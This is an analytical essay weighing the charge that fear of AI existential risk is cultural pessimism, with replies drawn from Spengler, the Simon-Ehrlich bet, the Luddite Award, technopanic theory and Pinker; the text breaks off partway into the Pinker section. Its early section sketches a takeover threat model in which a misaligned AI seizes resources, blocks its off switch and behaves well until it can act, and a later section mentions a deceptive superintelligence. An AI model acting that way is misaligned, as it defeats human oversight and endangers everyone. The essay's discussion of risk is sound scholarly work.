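# The charge that fear of AI is cultural pessimism, and the replies to it

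## What the charge says and where it comes from

Cultural pessimism is the belief that one's civilization is in decay and that the future will be worse than the past. Historians use the term, and its near-synonym declinism, mostly for a strain of European thought that took its modern shape in the late nineteenth century. Since at least 2000, critics have applied it, or similar terms, to people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently take the future out of human hands. The critics argue that the warning reflects a mood, that earlier prophets of disaster were just as sure and were wrong, or that the people who issue it think too little of humankind. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they are separate and each needs its own evidence.

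A clear example of the charge is *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), notes that a Berkeley computer scientist wrote in November 2026 for a graduate seminar on forecasting. Recht called the people around San Francisco who fear AI a "millenarian death cult", millenarians being believers in an imminent and total transformation of the world. Recht argued that people overrun by anxiety band together and read their troubles as signs of the end, and that charts and simulations make this old habit look objective. The precedents Recht gave were *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose computer model made similar fears look scientific. Recht also argued that scenarios of AI catastrophe are really design documents, because they distil what engineers and executives with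 trillions of dollars behind them say they want, which is a machine god that rules the Earth. Recht concluded that we should fear those desires, which is odd after tracing the fear of AI to anxiety, since the two fears are nearly the same.

Recht dismisses an argument with a few simple steps. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking, and they may succeed. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its goals line by line, and training can leave it pursuing something close to what they meant but different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's cartoon example is a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything within reach, people included, into paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with no one able to switch the machine off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to seize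 the resources, block the switch, and behave well until it can do both. Competition makes this worse, because a company or country that stops to check loses ground to one that does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that works on the problem, draws the starkest conclusion. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote its view that a misaligned superintelligence would act to "disempower and wipe out humanity". Other AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, think that outcome much less likely. Critics can dispute any of these steps, and many do, but the charge of pessimism is unusual in addressing none of them.

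### Three versions

According to the mood diagnosis, people warn about AI because they are anxious by temperament or belong to a culture that expects the worst. Since that disposition would have produced the warnings even if AI were harmless, the argument goes, the warnings give no reason to think AI is dangerous. Critics nearly always state the claim about temperament but not the claim that the warnings would have come anyway, although the conclusion depends on it. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about new technology, offers an evolutionary version. Its *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) attributes the fear to millions of years of evolution that left humans prone to see doom where there is none. That would explain why people in general are prone to alarm, but not why some fear AI and others, with the same ancestors, do not.

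The claim that warnings about AI come from a gloomy mood would be well supported if the people giving them were gloomier than comparable people about unrelated matters, had been gloomy before they met the argument, and kept the same estimates when the facts changed. At least one autobiographical account is evidence against it. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes moving from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. Borretti had been optimistic because machines took over nearly all the jobs of 1790 and people ended up richer and healthier. Borretti then came to think that if people become economically useless, they can no longer strike or sabotage, and the state has no need to keep them content. This is only one person's account, and moods change too, but Borretti gives reasons for the change that a reader can inspect.

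John Mueller, a political scientist who has spent much of his career arguing that fears of war and terrorism are exaggerated, makes the false-alarm argument in almost its purest form. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists eminent people over the past century who were sure that catastrophe was coming. A British prime minister expected the next war after 1918 to wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving toward a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The argument is that capable people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted catastrophe, that warnings about AI are of the same kind, and that these warnings are therefore probably wrong too.

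The charge depends mostly on the phrase "the same kind". Supporting it would take a list of past warnings chosen by a rule fixed in advance, including those that came true and those people acted on, and evidence that the case for AI risk rests on similar grounds. Mueller lists only failures and does not try to estimate how often such warnings fail, though this can be done. Mueller also quotes with approval a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped prevent the predicted nuclear war, the people who raised the alarm may deserve some of the credit, and the precedent then favours listening to such warnings. Mueller's other complaint is that someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of ending humanity within a decade can never be proved wrong, since that person mostly expects survival. This is true, but it also makes such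 a person unlike Morgenthau, whose failed prediction counted for more because he had claimed certainty.

Critics who accuse the warners of anti-humanism object to their values. They say that the warners regard human appetite and invention as dangers to contain, that people who thought this way in the past justified coercion and cruelty, and that decent people should therefore reject the warnings. Proving all of this would not show whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it would give reason to suspect the warners' remedies, and there the accusation has some merit. Pessimists Archive argues that stalling AI would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved, and points to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China as the result of governments acting on Ehrlich's fears. To show anti-humanism in particular, a critic would need evidence that the warners dislike growth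 and technology in general, or that they give no weight to the harm delay would do to people.

### Decline and its critics

The vocabulary for diagnosing such fear as a cultural mood is about a century old. Oswald Spengler published the first volume of *The Decline of the West* in the summer of 1918 and the second in 1922. He treated cultures as organisms that grow, harden into "civilizations" and die over a thousand years or so. He held that the West was nearing its end and that no policy could reverse this. Two arguments from the dispute over his pessimism are still in use. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, detractors charged him with "the social sin of pessimism", while he thought optimism naive, and even cowardly when it served to avoid facing the fact that life is transient.

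The label became more damning because of what followed in Germany. In *The Politics of Cultural Despair* (1961), the historian Fritz Stern, whose family had fled the Nazis, studied three writers, Paul de Lagarde, Julius Langbehn and Arthur Moeller van den Bruck, who loathed the liberal, commercial society around them and longed for a national redeemer. Stern traced how their despair became a political force and eased the way for Hitler; Moeller van den Bruck's 1923 book was called *The Third Reich*. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, Spengler's nationalist writing also prepared the ground for Nazism, though he scorned Hitler's followers. Since Stern's book, calling someone a cultural pessimist hints that their outlook resembles the despair that helped Hitler.

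Arthur Herman's *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997) made the general case against predictions of decline. Herman found that intellectuals had been predicting the collapse of the West for more than 150 years, and he took the failure of those predictions as a reason to doubt new ones. This is the false-alarm argument applied to civilizations. Herman also distinguished historical pessimists, who fear that destructive forces will overwhelm a civilization worth having, from cultural pessimists, who think the civilization was corrupt from the start and deserves its end. Today's critics tend to drop this distinction.

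People who warn about AI are, at most, what Herman calls historical pessimists. They fear losing the future to an existential catastrophe, and that loss is terrible only if the future would have been good. They also don't share Spengler's fatalism. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who are critical of MIRI, report that it calls for international coordination to halt or strictly regulate the technology, and for an "off switch". Psychologists explain declinism mainly by people's tendency to remember the past, especially their youth, as better than it was, but people can worry about a superintelligent machine without thinking the 1950s were better.

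### The defence of progress

The opposing tradition is closer to the present dispute, and its founding story is a wager. The economist Julian Simon held that when a material grows scarce, its price rises, which leads people to find more of it, use less, or invent a substitute. Simon thought human ingenuity was the one resource that mattered, and called it the "ultimate resource" in a 1981 book. In 1980 Simon dared Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

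Over the decade the world gained more than 800 million people, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms, with the basket losing over half its value. Weeks (2014), in *The Bet*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book on the affair, writes that in the fall of 1990 Simon received a sheet of metal prices and a check for $576.07, with no note. Ehrlich conceded nothing, and Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well so far.

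The bet is weaker evidence about scarcity than its fame suggests. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tested it over every available period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Simon would have won only 38.4 percent of them. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and fish catches. Simon refused, saying this was like betting on the condition of the track when his claim was about the athletes' times. Economists later calculated that he would have lost on eleven of the fifteen.

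Ehrlich's reputation suffered far more from predicting famines that did not come. Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). Even a respectful notice, Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), held that Ehrlich's emphasis on population had influenced oppressive policies and had not proved justified. Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* is harsher, calling Ehrlich's attitude to the poor anti-humanist and urging readers to judge today's environmental warnings with centuries of failed prophecy in mind. Ehrlich's name comes up so often in discussions of AI because critics can use it to support two versions of the charge, that prophets of disaster are wrong and that their errors hurt people.

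Two later books developed Simon's confidence into general theories. Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) divides people into dynamists, who trust open-ended trial and error, and stasists, who do not. Stasists include reactionaries, who want to restore the old ways, and technocrats, who welcome change as long as someone is in charge of it. An AI safety researcher who wants licences and inspections is much more like a technocrat than like Spengler, and a critic who said so would be making a fair point about policy.

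The physicist David Deutsch defined optimism and pessimism more sharply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His principle of optimism is that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, so people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, once they know how. He calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind" pessimism, a policy better known as the precautionary principle. Blind optimism is proceeding as though bad outcomes could not happen. He rejects both because they presume to know what people have yet to discover. His optimism does not guarantee that things will go well, since he thinks past civilizations fell because they lacked knowledge they could have had, and that ours might too. By this standard, a researcher who thinks the problem of controlling AI is soluble and works on it is an optimist, while someone who wants no advanced AI until its makers can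 prove it safe is close to a blind pessimist.

The arguments of Simon, Postrel and Deutsch all rely on people being able to correct problems. Shortages show up in prices, people learn from failed experiments, and knowledge grows out of mistakes. The argument for AI risk is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could be a mistake nobody gets to learn from. An optimist can answer that AI will fail in small, visible ways first and that developers will learn from those failures, as engineers did with boilers and aircraft. Which side is right depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether early failures resemble later ones, not on which side is more pessimistic.

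### The human race as destroyer

The main modern text for the accusation of anti-humanism is *Merchants of Despair* (2012) by Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer best known for wanting to settle Mars. Zubrin told Millegan (2013), in *The Long-time Threat of Antihumanism*, that two philosophies disagree over whether humanity is basically creative or destructive. On the destructive view, someone must have the power to limit people's numbers, activities and liberties. Zubrin traces this view from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population grows faster than the food supply, through eugenics and Nazism to modern population control and environmentalism. The New Atlantis' publicity for the book, *Merchants of Despair lecture* (2012), more bluntly equates antihumanism with the belief that people are "a horde of vermin". Zubrin counters that since 1800 world population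 has multiplied by seven and income per person by fifty, from $180 a year to $9,000, because people invent resources faster than they use them up.

Zubrin came to the theory as a nuclear engineer, after meeting environmentalists who complained that fossil fuels were dirty and would run out but who also hated nuclear power. Zubrin concluded that they hated it because it would solve a problem they needed to have. Offering worried people a remedy and watching how they react is a fairly usable test of motive. It doesn't quickly prove the critics of AI fears right, since AI safety researchers spend their careers looking for remedies. Zubrin's theory also fits AI badly because the feared destroyer is a machine and the people giving the warnings want to protect human life. The resemblance is in policy, since both the people Zubrin attacks and some of those who warn about AI would give an authority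 the power to stop an invention. Meanwhile, some AI enthusiasts hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, a view called successionism, so each camp can accuse the other of not caring about people.

Zubrin's treatment of global warming shows how diagnosing opponents' motives can go wrong. He accepts that the planet is warming but calls this a benefit because plants grow better. He dismisses sea level rise as too slow to matter, and he treats other people's view that warming is harmful as evidence of their ill will. A critic who has already decided that the people raising an alarm are hostile to humanity will take the alarm as proof of that hostility and disregard the measurements behind it.

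### Judging a belief by where it came from

Philosophers call the underlying mistake, judging a belief true or false by its origin, the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis mocked it in his 1941 essay "Bulverism", named after an imaginary boy who concludes that he never needs to refute an opponent, because he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain how the error came about. Lewis gave the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's psychology, only by doing the sums. If the sums come out wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why he got them wrong.

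The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, however. Guy Kahane set out the respectable form of the argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). If a person's belief is explained by a cause that does not track the truth, the belief is unjustified. A critic must therefore show that the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true. A forecast of rain is uninformative if the forecaster predicts rain every morning, and so is a prediction of catastrophe from someone who would have made it whatever the machines were like.

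A warning is weaker evidence of danger if it comes from a gloomy temperament, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a listener puts the danger at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, before hearing a warning. The warning should multiply those odds by the probability that this person would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not. If they would warn regardless, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 5 percent. If they are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 19, or a little under 10 percent. A gloomy temperament can lower the ratio toward 1 but not below it, so even if temperament fully explains the warning, the listener returns to 5 percent and the question about AI remains open. Recht and Mueller write as if explaining the warning this way had closed the question.

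Debunking is also more effective against testimony than against argument. When someone states a p(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable, a listener who cannot see how they arrived at the number has only their judgment to go on, so it is fair to ask about their temperament. But a listener can check an argument laid out in steps, such as Borretti's about economic power, regardless of who wrote it. The same applies to optimists, since a cheerful temperament or shares in an AI company would lead someone to offer reassurance whether or not AI were safe.

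Besides discussing evolution and cults, Pessimists Archive makes a technical argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had likened humanity facing a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a strong program. Pessimists Archive objects that a program can practise chess millions of times because chess is bounded and easy to simulate, and that the world is neither. This objection may be right or wrong, but its strength doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky is a pessimist.

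### AI as secular apocalypse

The most developed argument from resemblance compares warnings about AI with religious prophecy. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read futurists' hopes for robotics this way, and Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies the comparison to fears of AI. Thelot argues that the story of AI follows the same sequence as millenarian stories: a corrupt present (flawed human bodies), a prophecy (the promise of superintelligence), a time of trials (mass unemployment), a moment when survival is at stake (the risk of extinction), an intervention from above (the researcher who solves the problem of control), and utopia (abundance). In this comparison, the deceptive and persuasive superintelligence corresponds to the Antichrist. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 announced dates for the end of the world and concludes that the similarities make the warnings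 less of a concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

That conclusion needs a premise Thelot does not argue for, that stories with this shape are usually false because of their shape. A claim can resemble a myth and still be true. Cultures all over the world have myths about great floods, and rivers do flood. Thelot's own secular example of the sequence is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids do strike the Earth; one killed most of the dinosaurs. Because the template fits both the Book of Revelation and a real astronomical hazard, a reader cannot use it to determine which sort of thing AI is.

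The fit is also looser than it first appears, because Thelot takes the flawed body, the prophecy of transcendence and the final abundance from people who look forward to superintelligence, and the threat of extinction from people who dread it. Few people hold all of these beliefs. Thelot describes a cataclysm that is necessary for paradise to arrive, but the catastrophe MIRI fears serves no purpose, no faithful remnant survives it, and no kingdom follows.

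The resemblance to scripture may still help explain why stories of machine apocalypse spread so easily, which would be a reason to give their popularity less weight as evidence. It may also make readers wary when someone predicts a date for the apocalypse and then moves it. Thelot's closing questions, about whose futures the builders of AI have in mind and who would be left out, are equally pressing whether the fear of extinction is sound or inherited from scripture.

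## The Luddite label and the record of false alarms

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in cotton and woollen mills in the early nineteenth century. They were skilled users of the textile technology of their day who wanted to stop wealthy industrialists from taking away their way of life (Fortune, 2023). Today people use the word for anyone who rejects technology or cannot work it, and since at least March 2000 critics have applied it in that sense to people who warn about AI.

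### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Karin (2000) reported that Joy worried whether humanity would have any future, given the destructive possibilities of genetics, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics. He was particularly worried that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a swarm of tiny machines or robots more intelligent than their makers can multiply. Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement by humanity to leave the most dangerous technologies undeveloped by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

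Max More's *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000) quotes a message of 14 March 2000 in which a contributor to an online mailing list called this "pretty standard Luddite stuff". The only thing the contributor found bizarre was that the author came from the heart of Silicon Valley.

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, rejected the label in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They complained that Joy focused on the technology and left out the people. In the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither group foresaw that protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would slow the industry to a crawl. Brown and Duguid saw consumer boycotts doing the same to genetically modified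 food. They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every later step as trivial once someone has taken the first.

Part of their reply was technical and is now out of date. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Systems that learn from data now converse fluently. Their social argument has held up better, though it supports Joy as much as it corrects him. Brown and Duguid held that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had issued "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because their warnings moved people to act and so helped prevent what they predicted. If they are right, any list of failed predictions will include some that failed because people acted on the warnings.

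The philosopher Max More had helped to found the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted people to use technology to surpass their biological limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised both cures and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. If only the conscientious gave up the research, it would pass to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More therefore wanted open societies to speed up and to build defences as they went. This is still one of the main practical arguments against halting AI, and it doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also thought the developments inevitable, and in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he called for ethical guidelines and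 oversight rather than relinquishment.

More also thought relinquishment would be wrong even if it worked. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an infinite loss, and said that Joy had skewed the comparison by ignoring the people whom new medicine might save. That is a fair objection to any warning that counts the deaths on only one side. More also called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and wrote that better odds of survival would not make relinquishment the most ethical choice for someone who valued the free search for knowledge. He likened Joy's proposal to "anti-humanistic" myths such as the Garden of Eden. He was thus hinting that Joy was anti-humanist, though Joy wanted to keep the human species alive and More himself ranked other things above its survival. The two were closer on AI itself, since More granted that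 people must keep working on the danger of a runaway superintelligence.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea or policy. The 2014 award went to four American states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. The ten nominees for 2015 included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that ban red-light cameras, and "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, among them Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (ITIF 2015). In January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won, with 27 percent of a public vote (ITIF 2016).

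Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president, gave mainly economic reasons. He said AI would raise productivity and wages, and that science-fiction scenarios would scare off research funders. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), he asked which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He said paranoia about evil machines had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years, and he blamed opposition to innovation in general on "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology". He recommended an attitude of risk-taking and "faith in the future".

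Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor the physicist Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, but said they had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. That leaves his prediction that talk of catastrophe would deprive AI research of money. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark answered the nomination on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up, including a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI that came in large part from Musk. Investment has grown enormously since then, so ITIF's warning was itself a false alarm.

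Russell and Tegmark's best-known reply was that the label would also cover Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the most admired pioneers of computing and automatic control, who had warned that superhuman machines might cause trouble for humanity. If Turing and Wiener were Luddites, along with Musk and Bill Gates, "then the word has lost its meaning". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell added I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky to the list. He was answering Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had attributed the fear to ignorance of what new technology will bring. Russell compared the accusation to calling nuclear engineers Luddites because they want to control the fission reaction. AAAI, the field's main scholarly society, has since given Russell a prize, and its announcement, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award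 Winner* (2025), also traces the problem he works on to Turing, Wiener and Minsky.

The list of founders refutes the idea that people who warn about AI are ignorant of computers or hostile to them, but it doesn't show that their warnings are right. Founders of a field can forecast its progress badly. Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. The list also doesn't answer Atkinson's complaint, which was about the effect of the warnings, not the credentials of the people who make them.

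Another part of the 2015 reply no longer holds for everyone who warns about AI. Russell and Tegmark wrote that their movement aimed to keep AI research going by making it safe, and had no wish to slow it down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and others have asked for a halt. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reported that Russell was still warning of extinction in February 2026. A critic can now say accurately that some of those who warn about AI want to stop a technology, but whether that is foolish depends on the technology. A critic of the award, in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, asked whether the backers of the Nonproliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol,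 which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were Luddites too.

### Technopanic

Atkinson's remark about 200 years of paranoia is only part of the false-alarm argument. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, had already made the argument more carefully in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies. Thierer studied online child safety, privacy and cybersecurity, and saw recurring "fear cycles" that advocates drove by appealing to fear and inflating threats. His conclusion is mostly about remedies. According to the Technology Liberation Front's summary, *Technopanics Paper Published in Minn Jour of Law Science Tech* (2013), society does better, where such worries are valid, to learn,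 experiment and build resilience than to follow the precautionary principle, which would block the experience that people learn from.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, applied the idea to AI. They concede that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue levelheadedly. They criticize writers who show signs of panic: quasi-religious talk of godlike machines, constant allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no discussion of what those controls would cost. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, in which he proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

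Most of these signs concern style, and a writer can describe a real danger in lurid language. A call for sweeping controls may reflect panic or good sense, depending on how large the danger is, so a reader must already know that to interpret the sign. Silence about a proposal's downsides is a better test because it is a fault whether the danger is small or large. Yudkowsky does name one enormous downside, since the same essay accepts some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, though readers may reasonably find that more alarming than silence.

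Thierer's preference for resilience makes sense in the cases he started from. When a website harms children or a thief steals passwords, people notice the harm, adapt, and protect the next victims better. Resilience can prevent extinction only if smaller accidents come first, and the history of technopanics cannot establish that they will.

### What thirty failures would show

Even so, a long run of failed predictions should count as some evidence against the next one. Russell mocked the crude version of this argument, that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed what is now a standard way to do the induction properly. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If people had raised 30 alarms about human extinction and all 30 had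 failed, the probability that the next one is correct would be (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 1 in 32, about 3 percent.

The formula assumes that, before any evidence, the true success rate of such alarms, *p*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of 30 failures has probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which makes high values of *p* very implausible and leaves low values plausible. Averaging *p* with each value weighted by how plausible it now is gives 1/32. A sceptic may object that it is absurd to start by thinking extinction alarms are as likely to be right as wrong. If the sceptic instead starts at 1 in 100, with as much confidence as if that figure came from 100 earlier cases, the 30 failures lower the estimate to 1 in 130. That estimate is low mainly because the sceptic's starting figure was low.

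Three percent is low but not negligible. Few people would board an aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing, and a 3 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 250 million deaths on average. The figure is also only a starting point, to be adjusted for the specific evidence about AI. If that evidence is five times as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise from 1:31 to 5:31, or about 14 percent. A sceptic who thinks the evidence points the other way would lower the figure by the same method.

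The harder problem is deciding which past alarms to count. The table applies Laplace's rule to several comparison classes. The rows with 30 alarms are invented for illustration.

| Comparison class | Alarms | Came true | Estimate for the next alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced dates for the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Extinction alarms of every kind | 30 | 0 | 3% |
| Warnings of mass death, some of them right | 30 | 5 | 19% |
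| Scientifically serious extinction fears about nuclear weapons | 2 | 0 | 25% |

The religious count comes from the list of more than 200 doomsdays that Thelot cited. The nuclear row follows Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, a personal newsletter, which dates the first scientifically serious fears for the whole human race to the atomic bomb. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere, until they calculated that it would not. The fear of nuclear war between the superpowers came later, and counting this fear as a false alarm favours the sceptic, since the weapons still exist. The resulting 25 percent is no reason for alarm, because with only two cases it comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. The history of serious extinction warnings is too short to tell us much.

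Classifying a single case can be just as hard. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Mueller listed that fear among the false alarms. Civilization did survive, but the next war killed more than 60 million people, so anyone who had warned only of a worse war would have been right.

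The record of extinction alarms is biased, because if one had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Every surviving list therefore contains only failures. Suppose there are two histories, each with 30 extinction alarms. In the first, no alarm had any chance of being right. In the second, each had a 10 percent chance, so humanity had only about a 4 percent chance of surviving all 30. Survivors in either history would see the same unbroken run of failures, so on this reasoning they could not use it to tell which history they were in.

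Some philosophers reject the last step. They would say that survival is itself evidence. It was certain in the safe history and very unlikely in the dangerous one, so a person who finds humanity still alive should think the safe history about 24 times more likely than before. The dispute is unsettled, and it affects how much even a perfect list could prove. Counting events that leave witnesses, such as near misses, plagues, wars and the collapse of particular societies, partly avoids the problem. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would also leave witnesses, so some existential warnings can still be judged by their record despite the bias.

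### Coffee, tobacco and the critics who were right

Few people who make the false-alarm argument count past alarms. In his 2024 essay "Coffeepocalypse", the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked a popular example that recounted how rulers once feared coffee and inferred that AI would turn out harmless too. He parodied this reasoning by arguing that because a foolish person once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI is also a kind of fish.

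Alexander then considered two better arguments that people telling the coffee story might have in mind. They may want to remind others of many panics that came to nothing. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so anyone using the reminder fairly would have to show that needless panic is more common than complacency. Or they may be offering the story as one piece of evidence among many, and then its weight depends on how they found it. It would count for a little if it turned up in an unbiased survey of past worries, but for almost nothing if they went looking for it. Alexander admitted that his own side does something similar, as he had liked Russell's story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. He also noted that the rulers had some reason to worry,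 since people who met in coffee houses helped to organise revolutions.

The best answer to Alexander is that his examples don't test the sceptic's claim that most alarms are false. Tobacco and leaded petrol show that some dangers arrive without enough alarm, which could be true even if nine alarms in ten were mistaken. Alexander is right that nobody has done the survey, but without one he can't say the record is balanced. A reader of the essay on Astral Codex Ten suggested that sceptics may really be using the rule that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. The rule is sensible and gives some reason to discount a researcher whose salary depends on the danger, but it gives little reason to discount people such as Russell who had made their names in the field before they warned about it.

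Other readers observed that people remember averted disasters as false alarms, citing the ozone layer and the Y2K bug. The Y2K bug was a flaw in how older software stored dates that threatened to cause computer failures on 1 January 2000. Brown and Duguid, though arguing against Joy, also said that planned collective action had prevented a Y2K disaster. One reader, however, had expected serious damage because many small businesses did nothing about the bug, and was surprised when there was almost none. Both accounts can be partly true, so even this well-documented case is hard to classify as simply right or wrong.

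Some AI forecasts may already belong on the list of false alarms. Critics mock people who warn about AI for always expecting human-level systems soon, and they could point to the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, those people reply that their case never depended on imminent arrival. Logically they are right, since a danger can be real even if it arrives late. But if they gave a date and used it to demand urgent action, missing it counts against their judgment of timing.

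*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, argues that some past critics of technology foresaw real losses. Critics warned that writing would weaken memory, for example, and few people now train themselves to recite long works by heart. The trades that the Luddites defended also largely disappeared. The sceptic's list therefore contains many warnings of losses that did occur and that later generations stopped minding.

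That is useful against anyone who thinks past critics were merely foolish, but sceptics have two good replies. First, the examples again come from a search for favourable cases, and an opposing list would be easy to assemble, including predicted raptures that never came and the unfounded fear that *Dungeons & Dragons* would spread Satanism. Second, the warnings that came true were about the loss of skills, customs and livelihoods, and most people think the world that followed was better. If AI were a danger of that kind, the post would give us grounds to expect painful changes to which our descendants would adjust, but it doesn't support a prediction of extinction, which would leave no descendants.

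## Steven Pinker against AI doom, 2018 to 2026

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker shares Julian Simon's confidence in human ingenuity. His *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argues at length that reason and science have made human life better by almost every measure, and one chapter addresses existential threats, including AI. Recht and Mueller tried to explain the fear of AI but said little about the machines, whereas Pinker both diagnosed the people who worry and gave reasons for thinking that AI would not do what they fear. His opponents have been answering him ever since, and in the autumn of 2026 the argument became a quarrel in public letters.

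### The chapter on existential threats

Pinker made the false-alarm argument first, citing the Y2K bug as a case of technically trained people frightening themselves. He then explained such alarms by the psychology of risk. People judge an event likely when they can easily picture it, but each detail that makes a story easier to picture also makes it less probable. People also tend to take those who warn them more seriously than those who reassure them.

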